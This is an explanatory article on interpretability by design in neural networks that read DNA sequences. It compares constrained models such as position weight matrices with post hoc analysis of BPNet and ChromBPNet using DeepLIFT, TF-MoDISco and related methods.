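# Interpretability by design in neural networks that read DNA, RNA and protein sequences

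## What does it mean for a sequence model to be interpretable by design?

Interpretability by design means building a model so that people can read its internal numbers as quantities they already have names for. In biology, it concerns neural networks that predict some activity from a stretch of DNA, RNA or protein, such as whether a given protein binds there or whether a cell will cut and rejoin an RNA molecule at that spot. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the outputs match measured data. Usually nobody can say what a single weight stands for. The usual remedy is post hoc interpretation, which means training whatever network predicts best and then analysing it to find out what it has learned. Sequence biology is a good place to compare the two approaches because molecular biologists already know some of what such a model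 should contain.

### Transcription factors, motifs and syntax

A neuron and a liver cell carry the same DNA but use different genes. Much of the difference comes from transcription factors (TFs), proteins that bind particular short DNA patterns and help switch genes on or off. Their binding sites cluster in regulatory elements of roughly 100 to 1,000 bases. These include promoters, at the start of genes, and enhancers, which can act on genes more than a million bases away. *Perspective on recent developments and challenges in regulatory and systems genomics* (Zeitlinger, Roy and colleagues, 2025) explains that each cell type has its own combination of TFs, so an enhancer active in one cell type may do nothing in another.

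The pattern that a TF binds is called its motif. Motifs are short and somewhat variable, since a protein may require one particular base at some positions and bind any of several at others. Biologists have determined motifs for most human TFs and keep them in public databases. The core collection of one database, JASPAR, holds 2,633 non-redundant binding profiles from many species (Perez, 2026, *JASPAR 2026 tracks for 8 assemblies*). Interpretability by design would hardly be possible here without these databases, because a designer who wants part of a network to represent binding by a particular protein can often look up what that part should contain.

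Knowing a TF's motif is not enough to predict where it binds. TFs occupy only a small fraction of the places in the genome where their motif occurs, and some of the sites they do occupy lack the standard motif (Chen and Capra, 2020, *Learning and interpreting the gene regulatory grammar in a deep learning framework*). Part of the reason is that cells keep most of their DNA packed where proteins cannot reach it. Much of the rest depends on neighbouring motifs. Motif syntax is the set of rules of order, spacing, orientation and combination by which motifs act together.

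How strict those rules are is an old question, and Chen and Capra describe the two extreme answers. In the enhanceosome model, TFs assemble into a single complex and touch one another, so moving one binding site by a few bases can disable the whole element. In the billboard model, each TF contributes more or less independently, so the arrangement hardly matters, and losing one site changes the output without eliminating it. Most enhancers probably lie somewhere in between. This matters for network design because a model that adds up one contribution per motif suits a billboard, but an enhanceosome needs a model that can represent heterotypic interactions, where the combined effect of two different motifs differs from the sum of their separate effects.

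### What the experiments measure

The training data come mostly from two families of experiment. In ChIP-seq, the experimenter fixes proteins to the DNA they are touching, breaks the DNA into fragments, uses an antibody to pull out the fragments attached to one chosen TF, and sequences them. The fragments concentrate where that TF was bound. Variants such as ChIP-nexus locate the binding more precisely by trimming the fragments back towards the protein. Each experiment covers one protein in one kind of cell, and Zeitlinger and colleagues note that extensive ChIP data exist for only a few human cell types.

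ATAC-seq measures how accessible DNA is. The enzyme Tn5 inserts short adapter sequences into DNA wherever it can reach, and the number of insertions at each position shows how open the DNA is there. One experiment can find candidate regulatory elements across the whole genome from a small sample of cells, but it does not identify the proteins that opened them. Tn5 also prefers some sequences over others, and a network will fit those preferences along with the biology unless its designer separates the two. *Basset* (Kelley, Snoek and Rinn, 2016), an early and influential convolutional network, was trained on accessible sites from 164 cell types, measured with an older assay called DNase-seq.

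The choice of assay affects how far one can trust the name given to a part of the network. With ChIP-seq, each output is already tied to a named protein. Accessibility data don't provide these names, so the network has to learn the relevant patterns without them, and researchers name a part by matching its pattern to a similar entry in a database. Related TFs often have similar motifs, so one pattern may match several proteins.

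### Scoring a sequence by hand

The standard way to write down a motif is the position weight matrix (PWM), a table that scores each of the four bases at each position. The usual recipe, which Stormo (2015), in *DNA Motif Databases and Their Uses*, sets out, starts from a collection of aligned binding sites. One counts how often each base occurs at each position, divides that frequency by the frequency expected in background DNA, and takes the logarithm:

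PWM(b, i) = log [ frequency of base b at position i / background frequency of b ]

Take an invented TF with sixteen known sites, each four bases long. Thirteen of them have G in the first position, and each other base turns up once. The frequency of G is therefore 13/16, the background frequency is 1/4, and the base-2 logarithm of the ratio is 1.7. In the second position A occurs thirteen times and each other base once. In the third, T occurs ten times and each other base twice. The last position is looser, with eight As, four Gs, two Cs and two Ts. The whole matrix, rounded, is:

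| Base | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.0 | 1.7 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | −2.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| G | 1.7 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| T | −2.0 | −2.0 | 1.3 | −1.0 |

To score a sequence, slide the matrix along it and at each stop add up the four entries that match the letters underneath. The six-base sequence CGATAG has three stops:

| Window | Sum | Score |
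|---|---|---|
| CGAT | −2.0 − 2.0 − 1.0 − 1.0 | −6.0 |
| GATA | 1.7 + 1.7 + 1.3 + 1.0 | 5.7 |
| ATAG | −2.0 − 2.0 − 1.0 + 0.0 | −5.0 |

The middle window has the highest score possible with this matrix. Because the entries are logarithms, a score of 5.7 means that, under the model, GATA is about fifty times more likely in a binding site than in random DNA. A weaker match such as GACA would score 3.4. Whether that counts as a binding site depends on the threshold, and no threshold is perfect. The average score of the sixteen known sites is 2.7, but Stormo warns that a cutoff at the average would exclude about half of the known sites, so most programs set it lower.

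Every part of this model can be interpreted. Each entry is the amount that one base at one position adds to or subtracts from the match score, and the score is the sum of these amounts. One can also interpret the entries physically, as the contributions of single bases to the binding energy.

### The same arithmetic inside a network

A neural network needs numbers where biologists write letters. The common solution is one-hot encoding, which turns each base into a column of four digits with a single 1 in the row for that base:

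| | C | G | A | T | A | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first layer of a convolutional network slides small weight matrices, called filters, along this table. At each stop it multiplies every filter weight by the digit beneath it and adds up the products. For a filter F of length L over an encoded sequence S, the value at position p is

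h(p) = Σᵢ Σ_b S(b, p + i − 1) · F(b, i), with i running from 1 to L and b over the four bases.

Only one digit in each column is nonzero, so the sum over b selects the weight for the base that is present. With the PWM above as F, h is −6.0, 5.7 and −5.0, the same values as those calculated by hand. *Deepprune*, a paper on trimming such networks, accordingly calls its first layer a "motif scanner layer".

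The next steps also have counterparts in the hand calculation. Networks usually add a constant, the bias, to h and then replace negative values with zero. A bias of −2.7 acts as a threshold, and the values for the three windows become 0, 3.0 and 0. A pooling step may then keep only the largest value, 3.0, which indicates that the sequence contains a good match somewhere. In the simplest networks, the last layer takes a weighted sum of these maxima, one per filter, and converts it to a probability.

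Because of this correspondence, researchers hoped to read motifs directly from trained filters, and converting first-layer filters into PWMs became a common way to interpret these networks. The method in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks* is typical. It runs a filter over the test sequences, keeps those whose best match scores at least 70% of the filter's highest possible value, cuts out the matching windows, aligns them, and tabulates the base frequencies. Researchers can then draw these frequencies as a sequence logo, in which taller letters mark more strongly preferred bases, and compare them with motifs in a database.

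But the arithmetic shows only that a filter *can* hold a PWM, and nothing in ordinary training makes it do so. The weights need not be log-odds. Training adjusts them only to reduce the error in the network's output, and later layers can reduce that error just as well by assembling a motif from fragments held in several filters (a distributed representation). The logo procedure will produce a logo for a fragment as readily as for a whole motif. Getting legible filters therefore takes deliberate steps. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026), which reviews a decade of such models, concludes that unconstrained first-layer filters do not reliably learn motifs.

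### Three degrees of design

What they do varies a good deal in how much it guarantees, and the phrase "interpretable by design" gets stretched over all of it.

The mildest approach is to choose the training data and the form of the output so that later analysis works well, without changing the inside of the network. BPNet (2021), the starting point for many later designs, takes this approach. It predicts binding data base by base, whereas many earlier networks gave a yes or no for a whole region. This should help, since Zeitlinger and colleagues observe that training on high-resolution data at single-base resolution generally produces the most nuanced sequence features. To interpret such a network, someone still has to compute attribution scores, which measure how much each base of an input contributed to the prediction, and then look for recurring patterns among the high-scoring bases.

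A designer can go further and choose an architecture whose parts tend to be interpretable after training. Nagai and colleagues give the examples of pooling over large windows and using strongly nonlinear activation functions that amplify good matches and suppress the background. A filter in such a network will probably learn a recognisable motif, but one still has to check each filter after training.

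The strictest designs fix what each part of the model means before training. For example, one could set the filters to PWMs from JASPAR, freeze them, and make the output a weighted sum of their matches. Each trained weight is then its motif's contribution and needs no further analysis. Other designs make the parameters physical quantities, such as binding energies. But in both cases the designer fixes only what a parameter is supposed to represent. Training still adjusts its value to fit the data, so a weight labelled with one protein's name may include the effect of something else that tends to occur nearby.

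### The case for constraint

The best-known general argument for the strict end comes from outside biology. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged her field to build models that need no separate explanation, instead of explaining opaque models after the fact. She describes an interpretable model as usually one "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects known structure in the domain. She allows for a spectrum, from models that people understand completely to models with a single light constraint. A network whose designers chose only its data and outputs does not meet this standard, even if it later proves easy to analyze.

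Part of her argument is that explanations can be unfaithful to the model they explain. By an explanation, she means a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it matched the original everywhere, it could replace it, and an explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Even when the two agree, the explanation may rely on different features. For example, a rule about race can imitate a model of reoffending that uses only age and criminal record, because race is correlated with both in the data. Similarly, when two motifs usually occur together in a genome, an explanation could attribute the prediction to one when the network uses the other.

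Rudin also disputes the belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. In her work on electrical grid failures in New York, algorithms run on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%, while understanding the results and then repairing the data brought much larger gains. She also argues that finite data usually permit many models of nearly equal accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can understand, though finding it may be hard.

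It is unclear how much of this carries over to DNA, because her firmest claims concern tables of data whose columns already mean something, like age or number of arrests, and a raw string of bases is more like an image. Her example for images, though, closely resembles a motif scanner. The network compares patches of a photograph with learned prototypes, such as the head or throat of a certain sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities. It is roughly as accurate as the networks it was adapted from.

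The fidelity argument applies less well to sequence models, because post hoc work on them often involves no second model. The analyst changes a base or deletes a motif, runs the same network again, and records how the prediction changes. Each result is true of the network by construction, but it is hard to know what one can conclude from a limited number of them. Nagai and colleagues report that gradient-based attributions can be unstable even when the network predicts well on unseen sequences, and that scores which assign each base its own share of the prediction cannot represent interactions between motifs. Rudin makes a similar complaint that highlighted images show where a network found its evidence but not how it used that evidence.

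### The case against

Zeitlinger and colleagues take the opposite view for regulatory genomics. They argue that building prior knowledge into the architecture limits a network's ability to learn more complex phenomena and cannot capture rules that nobody knows yet. Biologists train these networks in large part to discover unknown rules, so Zeitlinger and colleagues judge that interpreting black boxes is currently the best approach. Unconstrained networks have recovered spacing preferences between TFs that match earlier mechanistic studies, without any built-in knowledge of the mechanism. Biologists can also test what they extract by editing the genome or building synthetic enhancers, whereas a judge reading a risk score has no such check. Post hoc interpretation has also entered the field's reference works. *JASPAR 2026* (2026) added 1,259 BPNet models covering 240 TFs, together with the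 motif patterns that its curators drew from them.

The disagreement arises because people want different things explained. Rudin explicitly means understanding how a model works, not how the world works, but biologists mostly want to understand the world. If a fully transparent model has the wrong form, they can see exactly how it makes its predictions and still get a wrong explanation of the biology.

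Researchers have already had a version of this dispute about PWMs. A PWM assumes that each position contributes independently, and Sharon, Lubliner and Segal (2008), in *A Feature-Based Approach to Modeling Protein–DNA Interactions*, found that in many cases this assumption does not hold. Stormo considers it often a good approximation, though not for every TF. More recently, Yan and colleagues measured how single-base changes affect binding and reported that the PWMs of most TFs predict these effects poorly. A re-analysis of the same experiment, *Positional weight matrices have sufficient prediction power for analysis of noncoding variants*, found that PWMs predict them adequately if the matrices are well chosen. At least some of the poor predictions therefore came from badly chosen matrices rather than from the independence assumption. With any constrained model, it is easy to blame the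 constraint for errors caused by poorly chosen parameters, because a poor fit alone does not show which is responsible.

There is some indirect support for the Rashomon argument in sequence networks generally. Nagai and colleagues note that broad searches over architectures and training settings routinely turn up many models of similar accuracy. They also stress that experiments sample only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so a network can generalise only if there is some constraint on what it can learn. However, the existence of many similarly accurate models does not mean that any of them is interpretable. Testing that requires building a constrained model and comparing it with an unconstrained one trained on the same data.

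## What did BPNet build in, and what was left to extract after training?

BPNet is a convolutional network that takes in 1,000 bases of DNA and predicts where the sequencing reads from a binding experiment will fall along them. In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) trained it on binding data for four transcription factors in mouse embryonic stem cells. They built their prior knowledge into the training data, the form of the output and the loss function, which is the error that training minimizes. The motifs and spacing rules that made BPNet well known all came from analysis after training.

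### Data sharp enough to show a footprint

The four TFs are Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4, which help keep stem cells in their unspecialised state. The experiment was ChIP-nexus, in which a trimming enzyme stops at the protein, so reads from the two strands end on either side of it and leave a footprint a few dozen bases wide. At Sox2 motifs, ordinary ChIP-seq gave a signal for both Sox2 and Oct4, while ChIP-nexus gave a sharp footprint only for Sox2. The training set came from 147,974 regions of 1,000 bases with reproducible signal for at least one of the four proteins.

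To use this detail, BPNet predicts two things for each TF and strand: the total number of reads in the region, and the shape of the profile, meaning the probability that any one read falls at each position. Avsec and colleagues separated the two because they expected the shape to depend mostly on nearby sequence, whereas the total might also depend on factors missing from the network's input, such as how tightly the cell has packed that stretch of chromosome.

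### From sequence to profile

The first layer has 64 filters, each 25 bases wide. Nine dilated layers follow, each with 64 filters that combine only three positions of the layer below. Those positions are spaced apart, and the spacing doubles from one layer to the next. A first-layer filter covers 12 bases on either side of its centre, and the dilated layers add 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 512 = 1,022 more. Any position in the last layer can therefore depend on sequence up to 1,034 bases away in either direction. Skip connections add each layer's input to its output, which preserves information from earlier layers.

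BPNet has no pooling layers, because pooling would blur the positions that the output has to reproduce. For each TF, one output branch predicts the profile shape from the last layer, and another averages the last layer over all positions to predict the total count.

Those ten layers contain about 117,000 weights, none with an assigned meaning. A 25-base filter is wide enough to hold a motif, but networks without pooling tend to spread each motif over several filters. Avsec and colleagues described such parameters as "cryptic, partially redundant" and did not try to interpret them directly.

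One component does have a fixed job. Binding experiments pick up some background signal that has nothing to do with the TF, and a control experiment can measure it. BPNet adds a small correction computed from this control track to the prediction it makes from sequence:

prediction = f(sequence) + g(control track)

The function g must be zero wherever the control signal is zero. During training, g fits as much of the data as the background can explain, so f is less likely to learn sequence patterns that merely predict background.

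### The loss

For one region, one strand and one TF, let kᵢ be the observed number of reads at position i, pᵢ the predicted probability of a read there, n_obs the observed total and n_pred the predicted total. The loss is

Loss = −log P_mult(k | p, n_obs) + λ · [log(1 + n_obs) − log(1 + n_pred)]²

The first term is the multinomial negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable the observed reads would be if each had landed independently according to the predicted shape. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the prediction, it equals −Σ kᵢ ln pᵢ, where kᵢ is the number of reads at position i and pᵢ is the predicted probability of a read landing there. Suppose ten reads fall on three positions as 8, 1 and 1. A network that predicts probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gets a loss of 6.4, and one that predicts a third for each gets 11.0. With a hundred reads in the same proportions,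 both losses would be ten times larger, so regions with many reads have more influence on the learned shapes.

The second term is the squared error in the total, on a log scale. The weight λ balances the two terms. Avsec and colleagues set λ = (α/2) · n̄, where n̄ is the average read count in the training set, so α = 1 gives shape and total roughly equal importance. Values of α below 1, which favour the shape, gave better predictions of both shape and total.

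On chromosomes held out of training, BPNet located the positions of high signal about as well as a repeat of the experiment did. Adding layers helped, most of all for Nanog, which suggested that Nanog binding depends on sequence well beyond its own motif. BPNet was much worse at predicting total counts, which measure how much protein binds in a region. Predicted and observed counts had a rank correlation of 0.62, against 0.94 between replicate experiments, and no choice of α closed the gap. BPNet's motifs and spacing rules come mainly from its more accurate profile predictions, which show where a protein sits within a bound region.

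### Scoring the bases

To find out which bases a prediction depends on, Avsec and colleagues used DeepLIFT, a method introduced by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. DeepLIFT compares the network's output for a sequence x with its output for a neutral reference r, and divides the difference among the bases:

f(x) − f(r) = Σᵢ cᵢ

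Here cᵢ is the attribution score of base i. For every connection in the network, the method computes a multiplier, which is the contribution of one unit's change to the next unit's change, divided by the first change. Multipliers combine across layers by a chain rule much like the one for derivatives, so a single backward pass gives scores for every base.

DeepLIFT uses finite differences instead of ordinary gradients because a network's output can saturate. For example, a network might output 1 if a sequence contains at least one of two binding sites and 0 otherwise. If both sites are present, deleting either one or changing it slightly doesn't affect the output, so deletion tests and gradients both give each site a score of zero. DeepLIFT instead compares the output with that of a reference sequence with neither site. The output is higher by 1, and DeepLIFT gives each site a score of 0.5.

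DeepLIFT does less well in the opposite case, where both inputs are needed. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, DeepLIFT's simplest rule assigns all the credit to the smaller one and none to the other. Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule for such cases, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. This matters in practice because TFs often need each other to bind regulatory DNA.

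DeepLIFT explains one output value at a time, but a BPNet profile has 2,000 values, covering 1,000 positions on each of two strands. Avsec and colleagues therefore summed a base's effects on all the output positions, weighting each effect by the predicted probability at that position. They treated these probabilities as constants, so they could compute the whole sum in one backward pass.

### From 51 patterns to 11 motifs

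Attribution scores apply to one sequence at a time, and TF-MoDISco turns them into motifs by clustering high-scoring stretches from a large collection of sequences. *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues, 2018) points out that attribution scores, unlike pictures of single filters, combine information from the whole network. Clustering should therefore bring the pieces of a motif back together.

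For BPNet, the software added up the scores in windows of 21 bases and kept windows that scored higher than nearly all windows in shuffled DNA. This gave 145,748 stretches, called seqlets. The software then extended each seqlet to 70 bases, aligned the seqlets and grouped similar ones. Memory limited it to 50,000 seqlets per TF. To compare seqlets, it also used hypothetical scores, which estimate what the other three bases would have contributed at each position.

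For each group, Avsec and colleagues produced the usual table of base frequencies, which records how common each base is among the aligned stretches. They also introduced a contribution weight matrix (CWM), which averages the attribution scores of each base at each position to measure how much it affects the prediction.

TF-MoDISco returned 51 patterns. For 18 of them, the frequency table was more than 40 bases long, and the copies were nearly identical along its whole length. Most of these 18 came from retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that have copied themselves around the genome. A tool that relies on frequencies would report the whole repeated sequence as a motif, but the CWMs of these patterns had high values only over the short stretches where TFs bind.

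The other 33 patterns all looked like binding motifs, but many were near-duplicates, partly because the analysis ran separately for each TF. Avsec and colleagues clustered them by similarity, inspected the clusters by eye and chose 11 representatives. These include motifs for the four profiled proteins and for Zic3 and Esrrb, two TFs that were not in the training data. New ChIP-nexus experiments then found both TFs at their motif sites, although the Esrrb signal was more diffuse.

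People named BPNet's motifs after training, using databases and published structures, whereas in a network with labelled filters they would assign the names beforehand. The advantage of naming motifs afterwards is that the list can include ones nobody specified in advance, such as a paired Oct4-Oct4 motif that biologists had not previously seen bound in living stem cells.

To find individual sites, Avsec and colleagues scanned the attribution scores of every region with the 11 CWMs and kept the 241,005 motif instances that had both a good match and a high contribution. More of these coincided with real footprints than the sites found by standard PWM-based tools, particularly for Nanog's short motif. When they trained a similar network to predict only bound or unbound, the same method of extracting sites gave less accurate results. This comparison is the best evidence that base-resolution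 output makes a network easier to interpret, although it doesn't make the weights more readable.

### Experiments on a trained network

A list of motifs does not contain their syntax. To get at that, Avsec and colleagues used the trained network as a stand-in for the laboratory. They placed motif A in the middle of 128 random sequences and recorded the average height of the predicted footprint, h_A. Then they added motif B at a distance d and recorded the height again, h_AB. Since B can produce some signal of its own at A's position, they measured that too (h_B, with h_∅ for random DNA containing neither motif) and subtracted it:

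effect of B on A at distance d = [h_AB − (h_B − h_∅)] / h_A

A value of 1 means B makes no difference. They repeated this for every distance up to 160 bases and every pair of the four main motifs.

The results showed preferences for ranges of distance between motifs, which Avsec and colleagues call soft syntax. A nearby Sox2 motif raised predicted Nanog binding, most strongly within 35 bases, but a Nanog motif had no effect on predicted Sox2 binding. The combined Oct4-Sox2 motif raised the predicted binding of the other proteins at distances of up to about 150 bases, roughly the length of DNA wrapped around one nucleosome, the protein spool on which cells store DNA. The other motifs had little effect on Oct4. This fits earlier evidence that Oct4 and Sox2 are pioneer factors, which open packed DNA so that other proteins can bind. The results lie between the two classic models, the rigid enhanceosome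 and the flexible billboard.

Random DNA with perfect motifs in it is unlike anything in the training set, which consisted of bound regions of the genome. As a check, Avsec and colleagues instead took real sequences and replaced one motif with random bases. The effects were smaller but had the same directions and similar ranges. Results also agreed across five networks trained on different subsets of the data.

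In the most surprising result, the predicted boost to Nanog binding from a neighbouring motif rose and fell with the distance between the motifs. The period was about 10.5 bases, or one turn of the DNA double helix, so Nanog apparently binds better when its partner motifs are on the same face of the helix. Nobody had given the network any information about helices. The same period appeared in the distances between Nanog motifs in the genome and in the raw ChIP-nexus signal, so it is not an artefact of the attribution scores. Earlier studies had not found this pattern, and neither did a version of BPNet with only one convolutional layer. The cause is still unknown. Nanog may touch its partners directly, or it may bind more readily to DNA wrapped around a nucleosome, where only one face is exposed.

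Counting motif pairs in the genome, the traditional way to look for syntax, is misleading here. Of the most overrepresented exact spacings, 83% were in retrotransposons, where two sites keep a fixed distance because the whole element was copied.

Avsec and colleagues then tested the directional rule in living cells. They chose a region with a Sox2 motif and a Nanog motif about 120 bases apart, and used CRISPR to change two bases in one motif or the other. Breaking the Sox2 motif removed the Sox2 footprint, nearly abolished Nanog binding around that motif, and weakened Nanog binding at the intact Nanog motif. Breaking the Nanog motif reduced Nanog binding there and nearby but did not affect Sox2 binding. BPNet had predicted all of these outcomes. They tested only this region, which they picked because it displayed the pattern clearly, so the experiment shows that the rule can hold in a cell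 but not how often it does.

### More than a list of motifs

Another test bears on how complete these extracted rules are. Avsec and colleagues fitted two kinds of linear model to predict how DNA accessibility changes when cells lose Oct4 or Sox2, which other researchers had measured. Models that used the activations of BPNet's last shared layer predicted these changes better than models that used only the motif instances extracted from BPNet.

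The last layer therefore holds useful information that the motif instances do not. Avsec and colleagues take this as a sign of effects beyond the sum of the individual motifs, which is why they went on to study spacing. Some of the difference could instead come from weak sites that fell below the thresholds, which are missing from the list of instances but may still affect the last layer. The spacing experiments recover part of the missing information, but only for pairs of motifs that somebody thought to test. Researchers use other tools, such as sparse autoencoders, to try to split the network's internal activations into separate features.

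Post hoc analysis therefore cannot guarantee a complete account of what BPNet learned, and no one can say how much is still missing. In an additive model with labelled parts, the list of parts and their weights is the whole model.

### How far can one trust the scores?

Everything above depends on the attribution scores, which have well-known faults. One comes from the one-hot encoding, in which the four digits in a column always add up to 1. The network is trained only on such inputs, so its behaviour on others is arbitrary. But a gradient measures the effect of changing one digit slightly while the other three stay fixed, and the changed input no longer represents a possible sequence.

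Any network f can be changed by adding the term c · (x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T − 1) at some position. For real DNA the bracket is zero, so every prediction stays the same, but all four gradients at that position shift by c. Two networks can therefore make the same predictions for every DNA sequence and still give different attribution maps.

Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, proposed a remedy that takes one line of code. At each position, subtract the mean of the four gradients from each of them:

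G_corrected(b) = G(b) − ¼ · [G(A) + G(C) + G(G) + G(T)]

If the gradients for A, C, G and T are 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, subtracting their mean of 0.6 gives corrected values of 0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. Adding the same constant to all four gradients would not change the corrected values. Geometrically, the correction removes the part of the gradient that points away from the allowed sequences.

The stray part is often large. In the networks that Majdandzic and colleagues examined, the gradient made an angle of more than 60° with the allowed set at about 5–15% of positions, and of more than 30° at about 20–40%. In synthetic data, where they had planted the motifs themselves, the correction consistently brought the maps closer to the right answer. They warn that it leaves every other source of noise untouched. For example, the noise that Nagai and colleagues trace to overfitting arises when the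 function changes sharply even among real sequences.

DeepLIFT also depends on off-sequence behaviour through its reference. For BPNet, Avsec and colleagues used a reference of all zeros, which is a sequence with no base at any position. They chose it because it agreed best with the results of mutating bases one at a time, a method that feeds the network only real sequences. But training does not control the network's output for an all-zero input. A common alternative is DeepSHAP, which, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains, averages DeepLIFT scores over several references. If these are shuffled copies of the sequence, they at least have a base at every position.

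The clustering step also has weaknesses. TF-MoDISco involves a long series of choices, which the 2018 technical note documents. If too few or too many windows pass the significance test, the software moves the threshold until between 3% and 20% do. The measure of similarity matters too. An early version used correlation, which the software has since replaced because a single high peak can dominate it. In the note's example, two series of seven scores that share only the peak have a correlation of 0.98, while two that agree on the other six values have a correlation of 0.87.

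The number of motifs also depends on which output one explains. *ChromBPNet* (Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues, 2025) applied TF-MoDISco to networks that predict DNA accessibility. The scores for total counts gave 26 to 47 motifs per model, and the scores for profile shape gave 49 to 114. Merging near-duplicates left 41 to 60 for each cell line.

It is hard to tell which motif list is right, because no complete set of true motifs exists to compare them with. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) scores lists by how well they match relevant known motifs, how redundant they are and how many entries match nothing relevant. The relevant motifs are database entries with support in the literature, so a real but newly discovered motif would count as an error.

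Some evidence of consistency counts against these worries. All 11 of BPNet's motifs reappeared, on the whole robustly, in the five networks trained on different subsets. Pampari and colleagues also compared two kinds of network trained on data from liver cancer cells, one on accessibility and the other on the binding of CTCF, a TF with a long and distinctive motif. The two networks' scores for individual CTCF motifs had a correlation above 0.89. Scores from a standard footprinting method, which looks for dips in the accessibility data, had a correlation of only 0.2 with the binding network's scores. The two networks have nearly the same design and were interpreted with the same attribution method, so they might share some errors, but random noise could not produce such agreement.

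### Simpler models and scores by position

Two newer methods address limits that cleaner scores would not remove. One limit is that a single number per base cannot express an interaction. Nagai and colleagues describe SQUID, which makes many mutated versions of a sequence, records the network's prediction for each and fits a simpler model to the results. The analyst chooses the form of that model. The parameters of a purely additive model resemble attribution scores, but the analyst can also include terms for pairs of positions or use a biophysical equation.

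This is an explanation in Rudin's sense, so her objection about fidelity applies. The objection is weaker here than in her examples, because the simple model has to imitate the network only around one sequence, and researchers can check the fit on further mutants. The computing time required currently limits the method to selected places in the genome.

The other limit comes from reducing a whole profile to one number before explaining it. If a motif lowers the signal at its centre and raises it on both sides, the two effects cancel in a score for the whole region, and the motif seems to do nothing. McAnany, Weilert and colleagues (2026), in *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models*, avoid this with PISA (pairwise influence by sequence attribution), which runs DeepSHAP separately for every output position, using shuffled sequences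 as references. This produces a table in which each entry P(i→j) is the contribution of the base at position i to the predicted signal at position j.

A heatmap of the table shows how far each motif's influence extends. In a network retrained on the original BPNet data, the Oct4-Sox2 motif affected Oct4 binding over about 150 bases, whereas Nanog motifs affected it only nearby, as expected if the Oct4-Sox2 motif opens up DNA and Nanog motifs do not. In a network trained to predict DNA accessibility in fruit fly embryos, a repeat of the bases C and A produced the cancelling pattern, a dip about 50 bases wide with raised shoulders. The repeat's score for total counts was zero at one well-studied enhancer. When McAnany and colleagues replaced 712 such repeats with random bases in simulation, the dips flattened and the totals hardly changed, which confirmed the heatmap result.

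PISA gives a more detailed account of what the network computes, but its inventors acknowledge several limits. They have no mathematical method for extracting general rules, such as cooperation between motifs, from the tables. A table also identifies sequences, not proteins, so it cannot show whether a motif acts directly or through an intermediate step. If the network is wrong, the table will accurately reproduce its mistake. Nagai and colleagues make the same point about virtual experiments, which often use sequences quite different from the training data, on which the network may not predict well.

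### Separating the enzyme from the regulation

A network can also learn the sequence bias of a laboratory enzyme. Pampari and colleagues trained an enlarged BPNet directly on ATAC-seq data, and it predicted well. But many of the motifs recovered from its profile scores matched no TF and looked like the sequences that Tn5, the enzyme used in ATAC-seq, preferentially cuts. These motifs did not appear in the scores for total counts, so Tn5's bias apparently affects where the reads fall within an open region but not how many there are.

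ChromBPNet, their solution, consists of two networks trained in sequence. The first is a small one that sees only closed regions of the genome, where few TFs bind, so that whatever pattern its reads have should come mostly from the enzyme. Pampari and colleagues ran TF-MoDISco on this bias model to make sure that it contained no TF motifs. They then froze its weights, rescaled its output to fit the full data and trained a second, much larger network jointly with it. For the profile, the two outputs add up on a log scale, which amounts to multiplying probabilities:

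log P_experiment(i) = log P_bias(i) + log P_regulation(i) + constant

For total counts, the two networks' predictions are added. Because the frozen bias model already accounts for the enzyme, the larger network gains little by learning the same patterns. After training, researchers disconnect the bias model and use the larger network alone.

This bias model is the part of the BPNet family that comes closest to being interpretable by design, because its role is settled before the main training begins. In the one cell line where Pampari and colleagues report the comparison, the combined model predicted as accurately as the enlarged BPNet without a bias model.

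Several tests suggest that the separation works. GM12878 cells do not make GATA proteins, so GATA motifs should leave no footprint there. The uncorrected predictions showed a footprint identical to the one the bias model predicted. The corrected predictions showed none. Pampari and colleagues also compared ATAC-seq with DNase-seq, which measures the same property with a different enzyme, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with no overlap. The average distance between the two methods was 0.81 for the measured profiles, 0.58 for the uncorrected predictions and 0.26 for the corrected predictions. The drop from 0.81 to 0.58 comes partly from removing random noise, but the drop from 0.58 to 0.26 is due to the correction.

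If the supposedly closed regions used to train the bias model include some weakly open ones, the model will learn TF motifs, and the correction will remove real biological signal. Pampari and colleagues guard against this by setting a threshold on the signal in those regions and inspecting the motifs. Training the bias model on bare DNA, stripped of all proteins, worked less well because Tn5 behaves differently there, and it left excess G and C in the corrected motifs. Some patterns reflect both bias and biology. McAnany and colleagues found that a CA repeat resembling the one behind the dips in fruit fly enhancers is also part of Tn5's own preference, and they had to tell the two apart.

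*Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* trained 1,015 ChromBPNet models covering 203 cell types, all with one bias model from a single group of heart cells. This paper too checked that the bias model had learned Tn5's motifs and no TF motifs.

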